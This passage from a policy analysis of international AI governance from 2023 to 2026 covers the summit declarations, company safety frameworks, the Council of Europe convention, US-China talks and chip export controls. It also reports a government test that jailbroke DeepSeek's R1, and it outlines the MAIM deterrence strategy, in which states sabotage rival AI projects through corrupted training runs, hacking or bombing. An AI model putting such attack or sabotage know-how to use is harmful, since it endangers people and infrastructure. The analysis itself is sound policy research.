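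The commitments are much weaker than the warning. The signatories "resolve to intensify and sustain" their cooperation, and set an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and making their own national policies to deal with them. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" qualify their commitments five times. The text does not oblige any government to test a model, share a result or restrain a company.

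On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU went further. They met the heads of AI companies and recognised the importance of working together on safety testing, as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records. China did not join them.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, governments adopted the three texts collected in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China signed none of them, although the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) reports that Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person and that China took part in the discussions on safety. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign the ministers' statement either. Mexico and New Zealand signed it, having not signed at Bletchley.

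| Text | Governments | What they undertook | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including China, and the EU | To study frontier risks together and make national policies for them | 2 |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing, November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU | To work with companies on testing models | 3, in intention |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | To support AI safety institutes and cooperation among them | 2 |
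| Seoul Statement of Intent, May 2024 | The same governments | To develop a network for AI safety science, which might share information on models and create tests jointly | 3, in intention |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | To help identify thresholds of severe risk and share good practice | 2 |

The Statement of Intent led to a network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024. The ministers made the most ambitious promise, which was to work with companies and researchers to define the level of risk at which a model would be too dangerous without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France in February 2025. That summit ended without any agreed thresholds, and each company still decided for itself what counted as too dangerous.

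### Which companies kept their promises

At Bletchley, four major AI developers agreed to open their models to government testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the access it expected, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Cooperation then improved, and by the end of the year the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. But access still depended on the companies' consent, which no law required them to give.

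In Seoul, 16 companies accepted the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and the level at which it would consider them intolerable. If safeguards could not keep a risk below that level, the company promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as the UK government announced. The frameworks were due before the summit in France. By then, 20 organisations had made the commitments, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

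METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, all of them among the 20. xAI's framework was a draft.

It is harder to judge whether a company has kept the stronger promise, to stop if a risk becomes intolerable. The company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and can revise its framework later. If a developer never stops, outsiders usually can't tell whether its models are safe or its threshold is too high.

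In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing detailed safety information. Google said it was meeting its commitments. No institution had the authority to rule on the dispute.

### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Unlike the summit declarations, the convention is a treaty. Each party must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). It must also assess and reduce the risks AI poses to all three, give people a way to complain when AI violates their rights, and appoint an independent body to oversee compliance. Within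 two years of joining, it must report on its own conduct to a conference of all the parties.

The treaty gives governments more freedom in how they cover companies. A party may apply the treaty's obligations to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen. Norway has chosen to apply the obligations directly. The EU will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine prefers other measures.

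The largest gap concerns security. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities should still respect international law and democratic institutions. According to Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), this exemption applies whatever type of organisation does the work, so it could cover a private company. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law quoted by SecurityWeek, doubted that anyone could enforce the convention's principles effectively because they were so broad and full of caveats.

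The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion matters more for loss of control, because researchers who fear it worry partly about what a system might do inside a laboratory before its release. A government could argue that the convention doesn't cover such a system until testing has already put people at risk. Even where the convention applies, it sets no limit on how capable a system may be.

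According to the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the convention had 21 signatories by late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three. Even if the remaining ratifications had come in November 2026, the waiting period would have delayed entry into force until March 2027.

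China did not help draft the convention, so it can't sign. It could join later only by invitation, which would require the unanimous consent of the existing parties.

The delay is partly procedural, since many governments need a parliamentary vote or new domestic rules before they can ratify. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) also suggests a political reason. The conference of the parties could interpret the convention and gradually build expectations about how states should behave, though it would not be a court. A government that signs without ratifying gets credit for supporting the treaty but avoids that scrutiny. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this "expressive hard law", meaning that the treaty is binding in form but for now mainly signals support.

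Under the law of treaties, a state that has signed the convention must avoid acts that would defeat its purpose, even before ratifying it. Once in force, the convention would be at level 5, a binding agreement without outside inspectors. Until then, its signatories have accepted little more than shared principles, which is level 2.

### Geneva: two delegations with different aims

Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their governments' experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials from the two governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which also included Department of Commerce officials, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Yang Tao,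 head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a delegation from six government and Communist Party bodies.

The two governments published separate accounts. The United States said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and wanted to keep communication open. China, in an account translated by Geopolitechs (2024), called for the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI and protested against US restrictions. Both governments accepted that AI brought risks as well as opportunities. But the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, as China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported.

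This was because, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States had brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme dangers, while China had brought foreign policy experts who wanted American export controls lifted. The official delegation lists partly support this account. China's science and industry ministries did attend, but a diplomat responsible for relations with North America led its delegation, whereas both leaders of the American delegation specialised in technology.

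Four people who attended gave a similar account in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the Chinese side dismissed the American worry about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back. Two months earlier, leading Chinese scientists in Beijing had endorsed red lines against that danger. The officials may have disagreed with the scientists or cared more about chips.

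In the two-state example, restraint depended on both states believing in the danger and trusting each other. Belief and trust were both weak in Geneva. The Chinese officials appeared to think the danger was remote, and the chip controls gave them a reason to doubt American motives, since the United States was proposing to discuss limits on AI while already restricting China's computing power.

It might have suited China to strengthen its safety measures in return for looser US chip controls. The United States rejected such a trade in 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment argues that it should do so again. China would keep any chips it had received even if it later dropped its safety measures, and the United States had no agreed way to check that those measures were working. The opposing argument is that China had little reason to accept limits while the United States offered nothing China valued.

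The Geneva meeting was therefore level 1 (talks). The two governments held no second round that year, and AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* calls what followed a two-year freeze. The freeze ended in May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue.

### Lima: human control of nuclear weapons

Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Each government reported this understanding in its own account of the meeting, and neither signed a treaty.

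The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment for their own arsenals, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The Lima statement included China but not Russia, so it fell short of the joint pledge that the US commission on AI had recommended in 2021.

The leaders could agree on this more easily than on advanced AI in general because neither gave up anything he wanted. A president who let a machine decide on a nuclear launch would hand over his own most important power. The statement also didn't cover chips, companies or the race to build better models.

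The Lima statement leaves much about human control undefined. Software could analyse a supposed attack, recommend a response and leave a president a few minutes to approve it. A human would still make the decision, but perhaps with little chance to question the software's analysis. Neither side can inspect the other's command systems, and the leaders did not arrange any means of checking. The statement therefore belongs at level 2, shared principles. Biden left office nine weeks after the statement, before the two governments had agreed on what human control would require in practice.

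## 2025: governments put national capability first

Three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, governments met in Paris for the third AI summit. France had dropped "safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, compared with about 100 people at Bletchley. French President Emmanuel Macron wanted to talk about opportunity and investment rather than risk, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. By the end of the year the United States, China and the EU had all published plans to build more AI of their own, without limits on how capable it could become.

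### The Paris declaration and two refusals

About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the summit's declaration, as did the EU and the African Union. They wanted AI to be accessible, trustworthy, environmentally sustainable and good for workers. They also agreed to launch a platform for AI in the public interest and a network of observatories to study its effect on jobs. The declaration contains none of the risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. It belongs at level 2 (shared principles) of the seven-level scale.

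The United Kingdom, which had started the summits, refused to sign. It thought the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address the harder questions about national security. A minister, Twycross (2025), repeated these reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it hard to identify anything in the text the government disagreed with.

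The British explanation is plausible, since the government objected mainly to what the text left out. Days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits a greater concern with security. But it could have signed and still done more about security, and it had signed a similarly vague declaration at Bletchley. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it left British companies able to work closely with American partners. The government may have considered this too.

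The United States also refused and declined to give its reasons, Law Gazette noted. According to CSIS, it reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes the idea that it objected to diversity and inclusion as widespread speculation.

Vice President JD Vance came closer to an official explanation in his speech to the summit, which Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) transcribes. He told the audience that he had come to talk about opportunity and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He promised that American AI would remain the world's standard, that his government would avoid excessive regulation and ideological bias, and that workers would benefit. He also suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves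 from smaller competitors.

Vance offered to work with every country present if international rules encouraged AI development. He wanted allies to help keep AI and chips away from adversaries, and warned that countries which bought subsidised technology from authoritarian governments would lose control of their information systems. He described the danger of hostile states obtaining and misusing AI, but did not discuss whether its developers might lose control of it. The cooperation he offered was therefore mostly against China, and would have done little to slow a race.

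Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits because this one had produced so little.

### What Washington and Beijing concluded from DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. A week later, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia's market value fell by about $600 billion in a day. DeepSeek's models were broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. American researchers soon confirmed that the achievement was real by reproducing some of its results.

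The apparent price caused much of the alarm. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model on which it built R1, took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of owning the equipment. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times as much. A company starting from nothing could not expect to match R1 for $5.6 million.

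Trump called R1 a "wake-up call", the law firm Mintz (2025) reported. His AI adviser, David Sacks, thought R1 supported the decision to revoke Biden's AI order, according to FGS Global (2025). That order had required companies to report large training runs. So the administration treated a strong Chinese model as a reason to demand less of American developers.

Many in Congress wanted tighter restrictions on China. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China and restrict joint research. Internet Governance Project's *Reporter* (2025) criticised the bill as a threat to open-source software. In April the bipartisan House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek a serious threat to national security and accused it of passing Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025)).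 The committee recommended strengthening export controls and preparing for a "strategic surprise" from advanced AI, according to Mintz (2025).

Fortune (2025) reported that Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS study of DeepSeek, thought even extremely aggressive controls could not give the United States a lead of more than a year or two. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, competitors take the most risk when they are nearly level and know it. If Allen was right, the United States and China were close to that situation.

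Chinese leaders were encouraged by R1 but worried about its hardware. At a meeting with technology executives on 17 February, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that recent breakthroughs had eased his concerns about China's lack of advanced chip production. Ren was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028.

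On 25 April the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi called on China to "win superiority" in AI and master high-end chips and basic software, according to a translation of Xinhua's report, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, saw this as more bad news for Nvidia's sales in China.

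Xi also spoke of "unprecedented risks" and asked for new laws, early warning of dangers and broad international cooperation. In this respect he took AI risk more seriously than Vance had in Paris. But he did not suggest that China develop AI more slowly, and his instructions on chips were much more specific than those on cooperation.

### The main national programmes

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It lists more than 90 recommended actions in three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The actions include removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres, selling complete packages of American AI to allies and enforcing chip controls more strictly. The plan has no budget of its own.

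In November Trump also signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an effort with urgency comparable, according to the order, to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine the computers and scientific data of the national laboratories so that AI can speed up research. The department had 270 days to demonstrate the system on at least one scientific problem. In August the government had also taken a direct stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised the company in grants.

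China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy in August. The policy is mostly about using AI throughout the economy, and it covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its main target is for new smart devices and AI agents to reach over 70% adoption by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The money for chips comes largely from state-backed investment funds. In November, Reuters reported that officials had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. China's five-year plan, adopted in March 2026, continued the AI Plus policy.

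In April 2025, the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan proposed up to five "gigafactories", large data centres for training advanced models. It also set a goal of tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The gigafactories would be joint projects, because the EU and the host states would share the public cost. On the seven-level scale they come close to joint development, but among allies and with no limits on what the partners build.

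The table gives public commitments as they stood in early 2026, with three programmes from elsewhere.

| Programme | Public money | Compute | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: AI Action Plan and Genesis Mission | No budget in the plan. Over $320 million for AI in science announced in December 2025, and $293 million more offered in March 2026 | Two planned machines at Argonne National Laboratory with 110,000 Nvidia chips in total | Global dominance in AI; faster scientific discovery |
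| China: AI Plus and state chip funds | No budget in the policy. A 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) AI fund from 2025 and a 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) chip fund from 2024, both state-backed | 788 exaFLOPS (billion billion operations per second) nationwide in mid-2025, public and private | AI throughout the economy; self-reliance in chips and software |
| EU: AI Continent | €10 billion for smaller "AI factories", 2021–2027. For gigafactories, up to 17% of building costs from the EU and at least as much from participating states | 19 AI factories chosen; up to five gigafactories with about 100,000 chips each | Train advanced models in Europe |
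| Saudi Arabia: Humain, a company owned by the state wealth fund | No published total. Up to $1.2 billion in financing from a state infrastructure fund, January 2026 | US permission to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or their equivalent; a plan for 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 | Sell AI computing abroad and depend less on oil |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | 103.7 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) over five years from 2024, of which 10 billion is budgeted for 2026–27 | Over 38,000 chips for subsidised use, with 20,000 more promised in February 2026 | Cheap computing for researchers and start-ups; Indian models |
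| South Korea: 2026 AI budget | About 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for the year, roughly three times the 2025 figure | Up to 50,000 Nvidia chips for public projects | Become one of the world's top three AI powers |

The amounts are hard to compare because South Korea's is for one year, India's covers five, and China's funds will invest over a much longer period. Budgets can also lag behind announcements. India's allocation for 2026–27 is half of what it originally allocated for 2025–26, although the government promised more chips in the same month it presented the budget.

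Private investment is much larger in the United States, so public figures alone understate American spending. Trump announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025, but the $500 billion planned for its data centres was to come from OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and other investors, including MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi firm. At the Paris summit, France announced €109 billion in commitments, mostly from companies and foreign investors. The EU's headline figure of €200 billion combined €150 billion pledged by private companies and investors with €50 billion that the Commission hoped to add. South Korean companies were due to receive most of the 260,000 chips that Nvidia promised the country in October 2025.

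Nearly all the programmes outside China depend on American chip designs. Saudi Arabia needed US permission for its chip order, and Korea and India could build their own models only as long as they could buy the hardware. Their own models would give them some independence from foreign AI services but leave them exposed to US export policy. That exposure worried allies far more after the United States cut off foreign users in June 2026.

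### How the chip controls work

Under US export controls, a company needs a licence from the Department of Commerce to send certain chips to China. The rules also cover many chips made outside the United States with American technology, so TSMC also needs a licence to send restricted chips from Taiwan to China. The department normally refuses licences for most advanced AI chips.

The first AI chip rule, in October 2022, required a licence for any chip that scored at least 4,800 for processing power and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The processing score is the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Exchange speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

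A chip was restricted only if it exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could comply by reducing one. It slowed the A100's connections by blowing electrical fuses that it normally uses to isolate manufacturing defects, and sold the result as the A800. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. US officials had expected such chips to take years to design. According to CSIS, they understood the problem by December 2022 but did not fix it until October 2023, when they began requiring a licence for any chip with a high processing score, regardless of its connection speed.

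| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Data exchange, GB per second | Licence needed under the 2022 rule? | Licence needed under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No, until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

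Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay below the new limits. It has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power but faster memory, which makes it useful for running trained models. That strength became more valuable with models like R1, which do much of their computation after the user asks a question.

Just before leaving office, Biden's administration issued another rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. It was meant to close smuggling routes into China. The researcher Robert Trager pointed out in Fortune (2025) that it would also have given Washington leverage over countries that wanted a larger quota. Trump's administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and made separate deals with the Gulf states.

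US policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration began requiring licences for the H20, which Nvidia expected to cost it up to $5.5 billion (NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*). In July the administration agreed to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. By the measure in the table, the H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 and more than three times the limit set in 2022. The administration put the H200 decision into regulations in January 2026, and chip sales remained in dispute through that year's talks with China.

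### Did the controls slow China or speed up its self-reliance?

R1 is a poor test of the controls. DeepSeek said that it trained V3 on H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023, so its success is better evidence of the loophole in the first rule than of how the controls worked after the government closed it. Still, R1 seemed to many people to prove that the controls had failed. The Council on Foreign Relations's *DeepSeek* describes the argument that a company which could train such a model without the best American chips had shown the controls to be ineffective or even counterproductive.

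DeepSeek also admitted that access to chips was its biggest bottleneck. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had failed to train its next model on Huawei chips, which officials had encouraged it to use, and had returned to Nvidia's. This suggests that the controls were slowing at least one leading Chinese developer, and that Chinese chips could not yet replace the restricted ones for the most demanding work.

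Efficiency alone would probably not keep a developer level with rivals that have more chips. DeepSeek designed several of its methods to work around the H800's slow connections, so a restriction did encourage innovation. But American companies can adopt published methods too, and they have more chips to run them on. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI that better algorithms multiply the effective computing power available for AI by 3 each year, while growth in computing power multiplies it by 4.6, for a combined factor of 13.8. Over two years, a country with no growth in computing power would gain a factor of 9 from algorithms, while a country with both would gain a factor of about 190. This comparison exaggerates the likely difference, because China makes and smuggles some chips, and a model's abilities do not improve in proportion to effective computing power.

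Smuggling weakens the controls but does not make them useless. The Cipher Brief quotes the view that, even with current smuggling, the controls make AI development much more expensive in China. There was almost no demand for smuggled chips during the year when companies could buy A800s and H800s legally. Smuggled chips appeared afterwards, which suggests that the later rule made good chips scarce.

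The Foundation for American Innovation argues that lifting the controls would let China buy tens of millions of advanced chips and overtake the United States. That figure assumes Nvidia could make that many, but in 2026 it was on course to make about 6 million for the whole world. The weaker claim, that Chinese developers would have many more chips without the controls, is hard to dispute.

Evidence also suggests that the controls strengthened China's drive for self-reliance. Chinese companies that would have preferred Nvidia's chips now had a reason to buy from Huawei, and the government had a reason to pay for the transition. Ren's network of 2,000 companies is one result. After Washington agreed to license the H20 again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. RUSI's *Deepseek* (2025) concludes that controls had only delayed innovation in China's AI supply chain.

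It is hard to tell how much of this China would have done anyway. It had set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 plan, which aimed to replace foreign technology, in 2015. The controls may have sped up the effort and made it more popular with companies, but China already wanted independence. Ren had reason to sound confident in front of Xi, so his forecast is weak evidence of how far the controls had helped Chinese chipmakers.

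The controls may well have both slowed Chinese AI in the short term and helped China's chip industry in the long term. If the next few years of AI development are decisive, the delay is very valuable to the United States even if China eventually makes its own chips. But if the competition lasts for decades, Washington may have given up a market and a source of influence for a temporary lead. In either case, the effect on cooperation was mostly bad, because the controls confirmed the Chinese suspicion, already clear in Geneva, that American concern about AI came with a plan to hold China back.

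### The reasons for building alone

Both governments explained during 2025 why they needed AI of their own. Their decisions support some of these explanations much better than others.

Military advantage is a prominent American motive. In the Action Plan, Trump describes global technological dominance as a national security imperative, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. China's 2017 AI plan also called for civilian and military developers to share their advances. But a government that put military advantage first would probably not have allowed H200 sales to its main rival, since the Chinese armed forces could also benefit from the chips. Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. They may be right, but Chinese laboratories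 would get the computing power at once, and the dependence might never develop, especially as Beijing was working to prevent it.

Both governments also expected economic growth. Vance promised higher wages and new jobs, and Chinese state media presented the Politburo session as an effort to gain a "first-mover advantage" and a "competitive edge" (Cao (2025), in *Xi urges sound AI advancement*). AI Plus fits this aim because its measure of success is how widely people use AI. But growth does not explain why a country must build everything itself. Both governments accepted economic losses, China to depend less on the United States and the United States to make China less capable. Chinese companies could have grown faster in 2025 by buying every H20 available, and Nvidia would have earned more without controls.

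They therefore distrusted each other enough to lose money over it, and their distrust covered products as well as promises. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained hidden means of tracking it or shutting it down. Nvidia denied that it did. Some members of Congress, however, wanted chips to report their location so that officials could detect smuggling, and the Action Plan recommended exploring this. The same technology might one day help to verify an agreement.

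Distrust does not seem to have been the only obstacle, though. If it were, a government would probably have offered a limit that both sides could check, or at least paid for serious work on how to check one. Neither the United States nor China proposed such a limit on advanced AI in 2025. In the two-state example in the second section, trust matters only when a state believes the danger is large enough to make restraint worthwhile. The behaviour of both governments suggests that they did not yet believe this, despite what their leaders had signed at Bletchley.

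Of the reasons for building national capability, bargaining strength most plausibly helps cooperation, because a state with something to trade can ask for more in return. The US and China both bargained with technology in 2025. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked renewed sales of the H20 chip to China to an agreement on Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. After China announced much wider controls on rare earths in October, Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year trade truce in which each side suspended some of its restrictions.

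They used this strength to obtain minerals, revenue and lower trade barriers. Beijing wanted the chip controls lifted, but Washington did not ask for safety tests or limits on training in return for the H20 or the H200. By allowing the sales in exchange for a share of the revenue, the administration gave up something it could have offered in later safety negotiations. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, three days after the Action Plan appeared, but offered no limit on its own AI as part of the proposal.

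### Capacity that makes cooperation possible

Defenders of national programmes can reply that states need some AI capacity of their own before they can cooperate. An inspector who cannot measure what a model can do has to trust the developer's account. To agree on what level of capability is dangerous, governments need secure computers for testing models, people who can design the tests, and enough technical knowledge to notice when a result is misleading. American and British officials could test models jointly in 2024 only because both countries had already built institutes.

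The reply is right about testing. The Trump administration kept the US institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the Action Plan assigned it to assess national security risks in advanced models. China announced its own body around the time of the Paris summit, organised differently from the American and British ones. The US and China would at least both have specialists who could discuss the same measurements.

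National testing can also serve rivalry. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it could download and run without the company's help. The centre found that one version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This was useful safety information, and officials presented it as a reason to choose American AI. Chinese specialists could have checked the R1 result themselves, but they could not have tested the leading American models in the same way, because those models' parameters are secret.

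The argument also covers only a small part of what governments were paying for. Britain started its institute with £100 million, while South Korea's AI budget for 2026 alone was about fifty times as large. Testers may need access to powerful computers and companies' best models, but they do not need to own a gigafactory or lead the world. A middle power could reasonably answer that nobody will invite it to negotiate unless it has something the others want. This claim about bargaining strength is most convincing when a government can name the agreement it hopes to obtain.

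## 2025 and 2026: researchers' rival plans, from deterrence to a verified halt

A government that builds its own AI for bargaining strength still has to decide what to bargain for, and researchers gave conflicting advice. Some wanted the United States and its allies to win the race and set the rules afterwards. Others expected rivals to sabotage any project that came close to winning, and hoped to use that threat to create stability. A growing number wanted states to agree on limits and check that everyone kept them. The researchers disagreed about how dangerous superintelligence would be, how long a lead can last, and how much one state can see of another's work.

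### Win first, then set the rules

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early case for the United States to win the AI race. He thought AI systems could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies, which might make a decade of progress in a year. This would be the intelligence explosion that Good had described. It could soon give the leading country weapons its rivals could not resist. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to keep its data centres on its own or allied territory, protect its laboratories from Chinese spies, and eventually bring the work into a government project.

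His plan for safety also relied on a long lead, which would leave time to stop for some months and fix a problem. He wanted a deal with China, but only once the United States had clearly won. The United States would then share the benefits and promise not to use its advantage, and China would give up its own programme. He thought an earlier treaty would be unstable, because a state could break it and reach superintelligence before the others could respond.

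In October 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for a similar strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would scale up quickly, deny chips to its adversaries, and offer the benefits to countries that supported it. (By September 2026 he was asking for a coordinated slowdown.) In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

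The strategy depends on a larger lead than the United States seems to have. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. China would also have to trust the winner's promise when it could no longer punish a breach, much as the Soviet Union would have had to under the Baruch Plan. Winning would be worth little if the winner could not control its AI. Aschenbrenner thought that problem was solvable, but under his plan someone would have to solve it during the fastest part of the race.

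### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that rivals would try to stop any one country from building such a lead. If an American project succeeded, China would be at the mercy of the United States. If the project lost control of its system, China would suffer along with everyone else. Either prospect would give China a reason to attack the project before it finished, and the United States would have the same reasons to attack a Chinese one. They named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believed it already existed.

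The threat restrains a state only if a series of things go right:

1. Its rivals find out how close its project is, through spying or inspection.
2. They can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI work.
3. They can disable the project in time, by using insiders to corrupt a training run, hacking the power supply or, as a last resort, bombing the data centre.
4. The state believes all this and holds back.
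5. If it does not, the sabotage stays limited and does not start a war.

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested that states could improve the odds by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and using AI-assisted inspections to show that a project was harmless.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, doubted in August 2025 that states could see enough of their rivals' AI progress for deterrence to work. Spies and satellites can count chips and buildings, but a better algorithm leaves no comparable physical trace, and DeepSeek's R1 had surprised many Americans who were watching China closely. A state won't act on a breakthrough it misses, and it may attack if it wrongly believes a rival has made one.

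It is also unclear where the line should be. Hendrycks and his co-authors worried most about AI systems that improve AI with little human help. But companies automate research gradually, so there is no clear moment when this begins. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, argued that the line would have to come earlier and be easier to observe, so that rivals had time to respond.

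The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on escalation, as three RAND researchers pointed out soon after the strategy appeared. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, on secret intelligence, at a country that may have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied that a state can deter others without perfect information. That is true when carrying out the threat carries little risk, as with a quiet cyberattack, but such an attack might only delay the project. Their reply is less convincing for bombing.

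A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to hide its data centres or spread them out, which would make later inspection harder. Deterrence doesn't require states to sign an agreement, so it isn't on the seven-level scale. But the inspections that might make deterrence stable would be much the same as those a treaty would need.

### Two public calls for limits

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026 and to make the agreement "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 prominent people signed at first, including ten Nobel laureates and several former heads of state. The researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton.

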